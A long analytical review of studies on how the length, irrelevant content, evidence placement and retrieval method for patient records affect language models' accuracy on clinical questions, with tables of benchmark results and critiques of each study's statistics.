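- Patients with long records tend to be sicker. A woman with kidney disease, heart failure and a history of drug reactions presents a harder decision, even to a doctor who has all the relevant facts.

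Each of these needs its own experiment:

| Possible cause | Experiment that isolates it | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Text beyond the window | Supply the same record whole and cut off | Patient, question, model |
| Irrelevant text | Add unrelated notes to a case, a few at a time | Patient, question, relevant facts |
| Scattered or badly placed facts | Move the relevant sentences around the record | Patient, question, wording, total length |
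| Sicker patients | Supply only the relevant facts, then compare patients who have long and short records | Length of the prompt |

Many studies simply sort patients by the length of their records and compare the groups, which mixes all four causes.

### One decision with three amounts of text

*ObGynLongBench* avoids the problem of sicker patients by asking each of its 1,500 questions about pregnancy care with three different prompts. One contains only the evidence, one contains the full history, and one contains only the records from the day of the decision. The full history stops at that date and contains an average of 479 lab results, 82 vital-sign measurements, 25 notes and 6 ultrasound reports, or about 30,800 tokens in total.

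Language models did much of the work of turning textbook and guideline rules into questions. Three resident physicians who hadn't helped build the benchmark then checked 100 questions. By majority vote, they judged 96 answers correct, one wrong and three uncertain, so errors in the answer key probably explain few of the models' mistakes.

The table gives accuracy for nine of the 17 models, with the average for all 17 in the last row. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

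| Model | Key evidence only (%) | Same day's records (%) | Full history (%) | Change from evidence to history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 79.1 | 67.1 | 68.7 | −10.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.8 | 61.2 | 64.4 | −14.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78.2 | 60.6 | 60.7 | −17.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4 | 62.3 | 64.9 | −12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5 | 58.5 | 59.8 | −15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.4 | 52.7 | 59.4 | −16.0 |
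| Hulu-Med-30A3 | 74.9 | 55.8 | 53.9 | −21.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 64.0 | 48.1 | 41.3 | −22.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 58.7 | 48.6 | 51.1 | −7.6 |
| Average of all 17 | 73.0 | 56.4 | 58.5 | −14.5 |

Every model did worse with the full history than with the key evidence alone. But supplying less text doesn't always help. Fourteen of the 17 models did better with the full history than with the same day's records, which are much shorter but often leave out an earlier finding that the decision depends on.

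The three exceptions were all medical models. Two of them lost less than 2 points, which could be chance. Only MedGemma-1.5-4B did clearly worse, losing 6.8 points. Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-mini, which have context windows of 131,000 tokens, gained 4.6 and 2.5 points from the full history. This contradicts the researchers' claim that the full history was worse than one day's records for models with windows below 256,000 tokens. A 131,000-token window is also about four times as long as the average record.

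### Finding the evidence is part of the task

Length alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy from evidence-only to full history. The benchmark's question writers were told to leave specific diagnoses and lab values out of the question and to use neutral descriptions such as "follow-up in a high-risk obstetric clinic". A model given the full history therefore has to work out which medical problem the question is about before it can look for the evidence.

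A list of key evidence can make the diagnosis easier to infer. For example, decisions about cholestasis, a liver disorder of pregnancy, depend on itching, bile acids, liver enzymes and the week of pregnancy, and a list of just those findings is almost enough to identify the disorder. The evidence-only prompt also told the model that another physician had chosen the items and that they covered the relevant information, which gave the model no reason to allow for missing facts.

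A rough calculation suggests how often models made use of the evidence in the full history. Suppose that a model either uses the key findings, and then does as well as it did with the evidence alone, or misses them and guesses among the four options. If f is the share of questions on which it uses them, then for Gemini-3-Flash:

68.7 = f × 79.1 + (1 − f) × 25

This gives f = 0.81, and the same calculation for MedGemma-1.5-4B gives 0.42. The true shares are probably lower, because a model that misses the key findings can often do better than a random guess.

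*ObGynLongBench* doesn't test a prompt that puts the list of key findings above the full history, which would help separate the difficulty of finding evidence from the effect of length. If Gemini-3-Flash's score returned to about 79% with this prompt, the problem would be finding the evidence. If it stayed near 69%, the additional text would be lowering the score even when the key findings were listed.

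Models would still make many errors even if they searched the record perfectly. Gemini-3-Flash got 31.3% of the questions wrong with the full history and 20.9% wrong with the evidence alone. Some of the remaining errors may come from misreading test results. *CliCARE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites Hager and colleagues as reporting this weakness in 2024.

The researchers also sorted the questions by the evidence they require. With the full history, the 17 models averaged 61.0% on questions that need one clear finding, 58.9% on those that combine several findings from the same visit or close to it, and 54.2% on those that need older findings or trends over time. This fits the idea that scattered evidence is harder to use. But the paper gives these figures only for the full history, so the questions that need older findings or trends may just be medically harder.

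### Longer records later in pregnancy

Accuracy in *ObGynLongBench* also fell steadily across four groups of cases with increasingly long records. A model judge compared six models' explanations with the key evidence and found that the explanations made less use of it as the records got longer. We would expect both results if models lose track of evidence in a long text.

However, a pregnancy record grows every week, and the decisions change too. All 17 models were less accurate on a patient's later decisions than on her first, by an average of 5.4 points. To check the effect of timing, the researchers compared accuracy on the second decisions of 240 patients who had two each with accuracy on decisions after 30 weeks in patients who had only one. For the six models they report, the scores differed by at most 2.3 points. The stage of pregnancy therefore seems to matter, but this comparison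 doesn't show whether late decisions are harder in themselves or because the record is longer.

The paper reports results by record length only for the full history, though the benchmark already has the data to report evidence-only accuracy the same way. If evidence-only accuracy also falls in the groups with longer records, the decisions themselves are harder. If it stays level while full-history accuracy falls, the length of the record is a more likely cause.

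### The Finnish breast cancer records

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* reported much higher scores and, for the best models, much smaller drops as records got longer. Its 1,664 questions ask for facts about 183 patients, such as which breast had a tumor. The researchers sorted the questions into quarters by record length, from 1,420 to 26,739 tokens.

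| Model | Shortest quarter (%) | Longest quarter (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 96.3 | 94.7 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.4 | 93.8 | −2.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 96.9 | 91.8 | −5.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.3 | 40.6 | −20.7 |
| Llama-Poro-2-70B | 92.6 | 6.2 | −86.4 |
| Llama-Poro-2-8B | 74.5 | 0.9 | −73.6 |

Each quarter has about 416 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points for Llama-3.1-70B's change in accuracy, so its small drop could be due to chance. The true margin is wider because each patient contributed several questions.

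The researchers warn that the quarters contain different patients and different questions, so the changes in accuracy can't be attributed to length alone. For example, they asked the questions about tumors and treatment only for patients with confirmed invasive cancer. If those patients had longer records, as seems likely, the longest quarter would contain more of those questions.

Some questions were very hard for some models. To tell whether a patient had received treatment before surgery, models had to put events in order, and their accuracy ranged from 4.7% to 98.7%. A quarter with more questions of this kind would have lower scores even if every record were the same length.

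The best models may also have lost little accuracy because the authority that supplied the records had included only information relevant to breast cancer. A hospital's complete record would also cover problems such as a broken wrist or dental infections, along with routine blood pressure checks, so it would contain more irrelevant text at the same length.

### Text beyond the context window

The cause is clearer for the two Poro models, whose scores fell to 6.2% and 0.9%. These Finnish-language models accept at most 8,192 tokens, and many of the records were longer. Cutting off the end of a record would normally leave some questions answerable, so either the models often gave no usable answer or the researchers counted records that didn't fit as failures, probably.

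The main table's 90.6% accuracy for Llama-Poro-2-70B doesn't reflect this problem, because it covers only the 955 questions whose records fit within the model's input limit. A footnote explains the smaller set, but a hospital that compared only the percentages could choose a model that fails on nearly half its patients.

Two models with the same context window can fail in different ways. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 1,000 questions about 100 patients. The patient histories were invented conversations based on real hospital records, and they averaged about 35,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B both had 32,000-token context windows, too short for more than half of the histories. Given as much of the history as would fit, Qwen3-8B answered 56.9% of the answerable questions correctly. Mistral-7B's overall score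 was low mostly because it produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions, although 55.3% of those answers were correct.

A more common risk is that software drops the oldest text without warning. Akinrele and colleagues measured the effect by supplying only the most recent 7,000 tokens. A hospital admission in these histories averages about 1,200 tokens, so this keeps roughly the last six admissions. Qwen3-8B scored 83.8% when the evidence was at most two admissions back, but 36.1% when it was more than 20 back. The other three models' scores fell by 38 to 44 points.

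The size of the drop is uncertain because the published percentages suggest that the group with the most recent evidence had only 37 questions. The models still correctly answered 32% to 54% of the questions with the oldest evidence, even though the software had removed that evidence. Some answers probably appeared again in later admissions, and others could be guessed from general medical knowledge. A system that loses old records can therefore seem to work reasonably well, which makes the fault harder to notice.

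### When longer records go with better scores

In two studies, the longest records did not always have the lowest scores. Li and colleagues had models write summaries and treatment recommendations for cancer patients, then used three language models to score the results from 1 to 5. The table gives the scores for summaries of records from a Chinese cancer hospital.

| Record length (average tokens) | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
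|---|---|---|
| Shortest third (4,875) | 3.23 | 4.98 |
| Middle third (6,303) | 3.27 | 4.96 |
| Longest third (9,411) | 2.98 | 4.99 |

Qwen3-8B did worst on the longest records, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores barely changed with record length. On a set of English-language records, Gemini's summary score rose slightly, from 4.36 for the shortest third to 4.47 for the longest. Li and colleagues suggest that their system lets strong models benefit from the richer history in long records.

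The evidence for that is weak. On the Chinese records, Gemini's scores were so close to the maximum of 5 that they had little room to rise, and the judges may not have been strict enough to detect a decline. Software had also condensed each history and matched it to cancer guidelines before the models read it, which removed much of the difficulty of a long record.

In *PsychBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that whether accuracy rose or fell with input length depended on the task. They tested 16 models, most of them now several generations old, on 300 real psychiatric cases from three Chinese hospitals. The models scored higher on longer inputs when comparing possible diagnoses, but lower when recommending a drug. When naming the main diagnosis, models with 8,000-token context windows got steadily worse as the input grew. Models with larger windows got worse at first but improved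 once the input passed about 6,000 words.

Wang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which a longer record contains more useful information but makes that information harder to find. That's plausible for diagnosis, where an account of an earlier manic episode could settle whether a patient has depression or bipolar disorder.

The drug results could have more to do with the patients than with the length of their records. The study's reference answer was the drug that had eventually worked. Patients with long drug histories are often those for whom the usual choices failed, so the right drug is hard for anyone to predict. But the longer text may also have misled the models. A longer history names more drugs, and when Wang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models tended to recommend drugs already named in the record, even ones that had worked poorly.

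To tell these explanations apart, researchers could remove the failed drugs from the record and ask again. If the model then recommended better drugs, the old names were probably distracting it. If its recommendations were no better, the patient was probably just hard to treat. (This would be an experiment only, as a real prompt should keep the failed drugs in.)

### Adding irrelevant text to the same case

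*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of irrelevant text. The models had to decide whether a chest X-ray was normal, using the image and text about the patient. The researchers then added up to five invented, unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray or a brain scan, while keeping the patient, the image and the correct answer the same.

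| Model | Accuracy with no added reports | Accuracy with five added reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| MedGemma | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The researchers also measured the share of previously correct answers that became wrong. It was never more than 2.8% for GPT-5 but reached 21% for Janus-Pro, one of the weakest models. MedGemma 1.5, which had the largest loss in *ObGynLongBench*, lost far more accuracy in this study than the older MedGemma did.

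GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro ignored the added reports almost completely, so Restrepo and colleagues' conclusion that models treat all the text they receive as equally informative is too strong for these two models. But the test was fairly easy, because five reports are much shorter than a hospital record and a knee X-ray is obviously irrelevant to a question about the chest. The distracting text in a real record is often about the same subject as the question, such as an eGFR of 71 from three years ago.

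Misleading text can reduce accuracy more as it gets longer. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested the effect of adding passages of 1, 10 or 20 sentences to medical questions. With GPT-4.1 and MedGemma 27B, longer misleading passages caused larger losses, but passages that raised an alternative or an unusual case did about the same harm at any length. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy partly recovered when passages about unusual cases got longer. The paper suggests that the model may have treated these longer passages as irrelevant.

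So the number of added tokens is a poor guide to the risk. For the metformin patient, one more old letter recommending metformin might do more harm than ten more pages about her knee.

Akinrele and colleagues found that a long history may also make models worse at handling questions with a false premise. In an invented example, the question asks why a doctor stopped a drug that the patient never took, and the right response is to reject the premise. GLM-4-9B and Llama-3.2-3B both had context windows large enough for the whole history. On ordinary questions, they did about as well with the whole history as with 7,000 tokens of passages chosen to match the question (63.3% and 64.3% for GLM-4-9B). On false-premise questions, GLM-4-9B was 12.2% accurate with the whole history and 23.1% accurate with the chosen passages, and Llama-3.2-3B was 12.9% and 27.3% accurate. A long history may contain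 more events that nearly match the false premise, which would make the premise easier to accept.

### Where the answer is in the record

Even if a record fits in the context window and contains few distractions, accuracy might depend on where a fact appears in it. The idea comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024), which gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied only the order of the documents. The models did best when the document with the answer was near the beginning or the end and worst when it was in the middle. The gap was as large as 20 percentage points, according to *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026).

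Basu looked for the same pattern in real patient records from Stanford, using existing answers from six older model setups. Three were versions of GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window, and the others were MPT-7B and two Vicuna models. Basu located the evidence for 366 question-and-answer pairs, divided each patient's timeline into tenths and measured accuracy by the tenth in which the evidence appeared. Accuracy was highest, at 59.5%, when the evidence was 20% to 30% of the way through the record, and lowest, at 37.6%, when it was 70% to 80% of the way through. Basu presents this 21.9-point gap as a clinical version of the lost-in-the-middle effect.

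The data don't support that interpretation well. Basu compares the middle of the record (30% to 70%) with the edges, and the best and worst tenths are both at the edges. Average accuracy was only 2.0 points lower in the middle (43.2%) than at the edges (45.2%).

The larger gap could also be chance. With about 37 questions in each tenth, the published intervals imply a standard error of about 7 points. If position had no effect at all, the best of ten such scores would still beat the worst by about 3.1 standard errors on average:

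3.1 × 7 ≈ 22 points

That is almost exactly the gap Basu found. The paper gives a 95% interval of 17.7 to 45.2 points, but the interval's lopsided shape suggests that the calculation picked a new best and worst tenth for each simulated sample. If so, the interval doesn't rule out chance. The best score minus the worst can never be negative, so the interval would exclude zero even if position had no effect.

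The average record had about 78,000 tokens, more than twice what even the GPT-4 versions could fit in their context windows, so a fact 75% of the way through the record may have been in a very different place in the prompt, or missing from it. Basu also observed facts where they already were instead of moving them, so any difference in accuracy by position may reflect harder questions about one part of the timeline.

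Wang and colleagues also tested how the answer's position affected accuracy, using multiple-choice questions about long psychiatric records. For two groups of models with large context windows, accuracy dipped most when the answer was 20% to 40% of the way through the record. In Basu's data, the best results came from part of that range. For another group with large windows, the dip came at 40% to 60%, and models with 8,000-token windows did better the later the answer appeared. These results show no consistently bad position, so moving important facts to the start or end of a prompt is worth testing but isn't proven to help.

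### Testing length with a current model

None of these studies tested the strongest models of December 2026 on full patient records. The commercial models in *ObGynLongBench* were fast, cheaper versions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did very well at ignoring irrelevant reports, but only in short prompts. The evidence for a steady improvement on long records is weak, though it is reasonable to expect newer models to lose less accuracy. In *ObGynLongBench*, the four commercial models lost an average of 13.3 points when given the full history instead of the key evidence, and the other 13 models lost 14.9. The commercial models used their default reasoning settings, while the others ran with reasoning turned off.

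A hospital could test its own model by taking 100 real decisions and having clinicians mark the sentences that each one depends on. For each decision, it would build nine prompts, combining three total lengths (perhaps 5,000, 30,000 and 100,000 tokens) with three positions for the marked sentences (near the start, middle or end). The rest of each prompt should come from the same patient's other notes, after a clinician has checked that it doesn't change the right answer. Each marked sentence must keep its date, because moving it without one could change its meaning.

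This requires 900 answers. Every comparison is between prompts about the same patient, so a drop in accuracy as length increases would be due to the added text, and a difference between positions would be due to location. The hospital should also log how many tokens reach the model. Otherwise, if the last ten pages of a record were cut off, the resulting errors would look like the model had failed to read them.

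## Choosing which parts of the patient record to supply

If a long record makes a model less accurate, supplying less of it might help, as long as the right parts remain. There are six common options:

| Option | Procedure | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | Put every note and result in the prompt, usually in date order | Anything beyond the context window, and facts the model overlooks among the rest |
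| Retrieval | Split the record into passages, score each one against the question, and supply the best few | Evidence that doesn't resemble the question, and the events between the chosen passages |
| Retrieval that favors recent entries | The same, with a bonus for newer passages | Old findings that still matter, such as a drug reaction |
| Running summary | Have a model summarize the first week of entries and update the summary week by week, then answer from the summary and the latest entries | Details that didn't look important when the model wrote the summary |
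| Page images | Turn the text into pictures of pages for a model that can read images, which takes fewer tokens | Digits and words that the model misreads |
| Agent | Let a model search the record, read the results and search again until it answers | Evidence that none of its searches match |

Retrieval can score passages by shared keywords, similarity of meaning, or both. A keyword search for "kidney function" would miss the invented metformin patient's result if it is recorded only as "eGFR 38". A search by meaning would probably find it, but might also return the eGFR of 71 from three years earlier.

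A recency bonus would help there. *ObGynLongBench*, the set of questions about pregnancy care, multiplied each passage's score by a number that rose steadily from 1.0 for the oldest passage to 1.3 for the newest. If the oldest passage scored 0.60 and the newest 0.50, the newest would then rank higher, because 0.50 × 1.3 = 0.65. This is useful for lab values that go out of date, but it also lowers the ranking of an old drug reaction, which may still matter.

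### Six options on the same pregnancy records

The researchers tried all six options on the same questions with three Qwen3.5 models. The table gives the models' average accuracy. The last column covers the roughly 300 decisions that depend on older findings or on trends over time.

| Option | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question | Cost or saving compared with the full record | Accuracy when old evidence matters (%) |
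|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 59.6 | 30,951 | | 56.4 |
| Retrieval | 58.9 | 4,308 | Saves 38,000 tokens per point lost | 56.8 |
| Retrieval favoring recent entries | 59.2 | 4,089 | Saves 67,000 tokens per point lost | 54.5 |
| Running summary | 57.9 | 61,968 | Uses 18,000 more tokens per point lost | 51.7 |
| Page images | 52.7 | 11,433 | Saves 2,800 tokens per point lost | 49.0 |
| Agent | 64.2 | 35,786 | Uses 1,100 more tokens per point gained | 62.1 |

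The agent was the only option that improved accuracy over the full record. It gained 4.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.6, and used only 16% more tokens. The trade-off is much less favorable when the agent is compared with retrieval, because it used about eight times as many tokens to score 5.3 points higher, or 5,900 tokens per additional point.

Both kinds of retrieval used about a seventh of the tokens and lost less than a point. That loss is within the margin of error, so there may have been no real loss, and the figures of 38,000 and 67,000 are very rough. These results make page images hard to justify, because retrieval used fewer tokens and was more accurate.

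On decisions that need old evidence, the agent again scored highest, at 62.1%. Its gain of 5.7 points is probably real, since the margin of error with about 300 questions is roughly 3.5 points. Plain retrieval did as well as the full record. Retrieval that favored recent entries scored 2.3 points lower than plain retrieval, which could be chance, though we'd expect a drop when the evidence is old.

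The running summary did badly on these decisions, most likely because it left out details they needed. The model read the last seven days of entries in full but saw older entries only in the summary, which it wrote without seeing the question, so it couldn't select details relevant to that question. On questions that needed one clear finding, the summary did slightly better than the full record (62.4% against 61.3%). A hospital could reuse one summary for many questions about a patient, which would reduce the computation per question but wouldn't restore the missing details.

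### Why the agent did better

Part of the agent's advantage may come from how the questions were written. The questions avoid naming the diagnosis, so retrieval that searches only with the question's wording may miss the deciding test result. An agent could look through recent lab tests, find raised bile acids, and then search for itching and liver enzymes.

The agent also worked in several steps, while the full-record prompt asked for the answer before the reasons. The models' built-in reasoning was turned off, so some of the gain could come from the extra steps rather than from better evidence.

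*Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) separated these two effects by testing three models on the records of 100 invented patients in three setups. In the first, the model received the relevant chart and gave a single answer. In the second, it received the same chart but worked as an agent, with tools and repeated steps. In the third, the agent received no chart and had to search for everything.

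| Task and model | Chart, single answer | Chart, agent | No chart, agent searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing diagnoses, GPT 5.3 | 0.705 | 0.661 | 0.841 |
| Listing diagnoses, Mistral Large | 0.669 | 0.628 | 0.810 |
| Listing diagnoses, Llama 4 Scout | 0.554 | 0.794 | 0.894 |
| Summarizing, GPT 5.3 | 0.342 | 0.196 | 0.142 |

The scores are forms of F1, and the first task gives more weight to severe diagnoses. For GPT 5.3 and Mistral Large, working in steps slightly lowered the score for listing diagnoses, while searching raised it by 0.18. On the other three tasks (summarizing, finding evidence and interpreting imaging orders), working in steps lowered every model's score, partly because agents that produced no usable answer within 40 actions scored zero.

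Park and colleagues conclude that agents help when gathering evidence is the main difficulty. That's plausible, but Llama 4 Scout went from worst to best of the three models, which suggests the search tools may have presented the diagnoses in a more convenient form than the chart did, perhaps as a ready-made problem list.

An agent may also come with instructions that the other options lack. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 469 questions about 100 real patients with myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. The model agreed with specialists on 75.8% of questions when given the full record, 75.4% with repeated retrieval and 79.6% as an agent. The agent's lead over the full record grew from 1.0 percentage point on simple lookups to 9.4 points on questions that applied clinical criteria to evidence from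 several documents.

But the agent had a library of instructions for different types of question. Without it, agreement fell to 76.6%, less than a percentage point higher than with the full record. Most of the benefit seems to come from telling the model how to approach each type of question. The same instructions might help a model that has the full record, but Moll and colleagues don't report that test.

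### An agent that did worse

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on much longer records. Its 508 questions are about 68 Stanford patients, whose records contain a median of 400 notes. A language model wrote the questions and reference answers, and physicians checked them. The main score, fact recall, is the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the tested model's answer.

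Many records were too long for any model, so the baseline filled the context window with the most recent notes. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest with this method, at 0.78. Retrieval by meaning matched or beat the baseline while using 69% fewer tokens on average. The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, improved the most with retrieval, from 0.43 to about 0.61.

Working as an agent lowered recall by 0.08 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.04 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the only two models tested this way. The agents had only a keyword search, which showed the first 100 characters of each matching note, and Opus stopped after about four turns on average. The agent in *ObGynLongBench* searched by meaning and saw whole passages. The questions also differed, since many of the Stanford ones named what to look for, such as the latest bone marrow biopsy, so a single search could often find it.

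These results also help separate the effect of old evidence from that of scattered evidence. For 63 questions, some of the evidence was more than 180,000 tokens back in the record. On these, recall dropped by 0.16 when the prompt held as many recent notes as would fit and by 0.25 when it held only the latest 180,000 tokens, but it didn't drop significantly with retrieval. Retrieval didn't solve the problem of scattered evidence, though: when an answer combined facts from several visits, recall fell by 0.13 with retrieval and 0.12 with recent notes.

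Most of the errors were omissions. In a sample of 50 questions, the record supported 99.2% of the facts in the models' answers. Clinicians find an omission harder to notice than a false statement, because nothing in the answer looks wrong. A hospital that uses retrieval should check how often the chosen passages contain all the evidence that clinicians marked as necessary. If some of that evidence is often missing, rewording the instruction won't help much.

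### Retrieval with a second round of ranking

AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, first published in October 2025, compared the full record with a more careful form of retrieval. Their software worked like this:

1. It split the notes into passages of 512 tokens.
2. It searched them by keyword and by meaning, then merged the two lists.
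3. A separate model ranked the merged passages again by how well they matched the question.
4. The software put the best passages in date order and added them to the prompt.

In a second version, the software replaced each chosen passage with the whole note it came from. The researchers tried three settings of each version, six in all.

The tests used four sets of questions about US hospital records. In RadQA and CliniQG4QA, the model has to find a phrase in a single note. In EHR-DS-QA, it writes answers that depend on one note, and in EHRNoteQA, it answers questions that may need several. The table gives judged correctness, which is a model judge's score, for written answers about records longer than 8,000 tokens. The average column is calculated from the published scores.

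| Questions | Model | Full record | Average of six retrieval settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHR-DS-QA | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.3 | 55.6 | 60.5 |
| EHR-DS-QA | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3 | 54.5 | 59.3 |
| EHR-DS-QA | HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 50.3 | 55.4 | 62.0 |
| EHRNoteQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 62.5 | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| EHRNoteQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 64.6 | 72.7 |
| EHRNoteQA | HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 70.7 | 65.6 | 70.9 |

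AlMannaa and colleagues conclude that supplying retrieved parts of the record works better than supplying all of it. The best of the six retrieval settings beat the full record in every row, but choosing that setting by its score on the test questions favors retrieval. The average retrieval setting was clearly better than the full record in three rows, about equal in one and worse in two. Whole notes usually worked better than short passages on EHRNoteQA and usually worse on EHR-DS-QA.

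The researchers also sorted 185 EHRNoteQA questions by type. Retrieval did better than the full record on questions about topics such as discharge instructions and the patient's condition, by 29 to 13. The full record did better on questions about change over time, but only by 22 to 15, which could easily be chance. Isolated passages could plausibly hide a trend, but this result is weak evidence that they do.

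### When the choice of score changes the winner

The same study compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. Both received the full record for every EHRNoteQA question.

| Score | QwQ-32B (reasoning) | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correctness | 75.5 | 67.9 |
| Entailment | 47.1 | 55.3 |
| BERTScore | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 89.3 | 91.0 |

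The reasoning model won only on judged correctness. The judge's instructions allowed extra information that didn't contradict the reference answer. The entailment score, which comes from a model that checks whether one text follows logically from another, penalizes answers that go beyond the reference.

AlMannaa and colleagues suggest that the reasoning model's answers were correct but scored lower on the stricter measures because they included additional detail. That may be right, but the reasoning model had no advantage on the multiple-choice version either, which doesn't penalize detail. Qwen2.5-32B was also the judge, so it was grading its own answers as well as another model's. None of these scores measures whether the extra detail would help or distract a clinician.

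Whether retrieval appears to help also depends on which score is used. For HuatuoGPT-o1-7B on the longer RadQA records, retrieval raised judged correctness from 35.6 to 36.6 but lowered entailment from 48.8 to 29.5. The retrieval tests excluded QwQ-32B because of time and cost, so the results don't show whether a reasoning model needs retrieval less.

### Questions about groups of patients

All the options so far assume that a question concerns one patient. *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records* (Kaul, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) tested questions about groups of 10 to 50 synthetic patients. Most of the prompts in its benchmark, PopMedQA, had about 64,000 to 256,000 tokens. One task is to find the patients in a group who most resemble each other, as a health department might do when looking for an outbreak.

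Compressing the input made the models perform worse. Kaul and colleagues tried supplying the text as page images and using a program to delete less informative words, and the models often failed to follow the instructions afterward. The researchers also tried three agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code with a limit of $5 per answer. Two of the three often lowered performance, and the researchers found no gains large enough to justify the cost. Reasoning was the only kind of change that generally helped.

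The outbreak task differs from the pregnancy questions mostly in whether the work can be divided. An agent searching for one woman's bile acid result can check each passage separately. In the outbreak task, a rash matters only if other patients have the same rash, so no single record shows whether it is relevant. Fifty patients make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs to compare. If an agent summarizes each patient separately, it selects details before comparing patients, so it may leave out the rash.

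Many other questions about groups of patients are easy to split by patient. To count the patients with an eGFR below 45, for example, software can check each record and add up the results. An agent or a plain database query should do well on that.

### Shorter ways to write medical codes

Much of the length in these prompts came from medical codes. A code with its description, such as "ICD-10 I21: Acute myocardial infarction", takes 8 to 20 tokens, and a record can contain thousands of them. Kaul and colleagues compared shortening the description, using the code alone, and using a codebook. The codebook lists each description once at the start of the prompt with a number, such as #144, and the rest of the prompt uses only the number.

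Suppose a description takes 14 tokens and the number that stands for it in a codebook takes 3. If a blood pressure code appears 50 times, writing out the description each time takes 700 tokens, while defining the number once and then using it takes 14 + 3 + 50 × 3 = 167. For a code that appears only once, the codebook takes more tokens, 20 instead of 14. The model also has to connect each number with a description that may be 100,000 tokens earlier. The researchers found that changing the format was generally ineffective, so a shorter prompt didn't make up for this added difficulty.

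Bare codes are shorter still, but the model has to interpret each one correctly, and the codes have to be right. One of the published sample records lists 37 °C under the code for thyrotropin, a hormone that doctors measure to check the thyroid. A human reader would guess that the value is a body temperature, but the mistake is much harder to see when the record gives only the code number.

### Which half of a text to keep

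The simplest way to shorten a text is to cut off its beginning or end. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested this with MedGemma-4B on 1,000 PubMedQA questions and advise cutting from the end, but their description of the experiment supports cutting from the beginning.

| Text supplied, according to the results table | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full abstract | 45.8 |
| Last half ("back-truncated") | 44.5 |
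| Concluding sentences only | 41.9 |
| No abstract | 34.5 |
| Introductory sentences only | 28.9 |
| First half ("front-truncated") | 13.8 |

The methods section and this table use "back-truncated" to mean that the model received the last half of the text. The discussion, however, uses the term to mean that the end was missing, and concludes that models need the beginning of a text.

The table's version is more likely to be right, because abstracts usually give their findings near the end, and the model scored 13 points higher with only the concluding sentences than with only the introductory ones. If the table is right, it is better to keep the end. The published code should show which half the model received.

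Even then, the result would be weak evidence about patient records. The score of 13.8% is far below the 33% expected from random guessing, so something besides missing information probably lowered it. When the findings were missing, the model may have always answered "maybe", which is rarely the correct answer in PubMedQA.

The information lost when a patient record is cut depends on how the software sorted the entries, since a record doesn't build up to a conclusion as an abstract does. Moll and colleagues put the newest documents first and stopped when the context window was full, so only the oldest were left out. If the oldest entries had come first, the same cut would have removed recent results such as last week's eGFR.

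## Testing prompts with real users and their own wording

In most of the tests so far, a researcher or clinician wrote the case or selected the record. Patients who type a question into a chatbot often don't know which facts matter. They leave some out, use everyday words, make typing errors, mention unrelated problems and sometimes suggest the answer themselves. A prompt that did well on prepared cases may do worse on messages like these.

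Suppose a clinic's chatbot has the simplified rule against starting metformin when the latest eGFR is below 45, and the invented patient writes to it herself:

| What changes | Her message | Right reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prepared case) | "Woman, 68, type 2 diabetes. Has never taken metformin. eGFR last week: 38. Start metformin today?" | No |
| Lay terms | "I'm 68 and have sugar diabetes. Never had metformin. My kidney score was 38 last week. Should I start it?" | No |
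| Typing errors | "im 68 type 2 diabtes never had metformin, egfr 38 last week shoud i start" | No |
| Unrelated detail | Adds "My knee has been bad since March." | No |
| Suggested answer | Adds "My sister is a nurse and says it's definitely fine." | No |
| Missing fact | Leaves out the kidney result | Ask for the latest kidney result |

The last row needs different scoring, because a marking program that accepts only "Yes" or "No" would count a sensible question as an error.

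### Changing tone and typing but not the facts

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, measured how much such changes affect models' answers when the clinical facts stay the same. They used 61 questions from cancer patients, with case summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each in nine ways and gave every version to GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. They then used Llama-3-8B to classify whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or use other medical resources.

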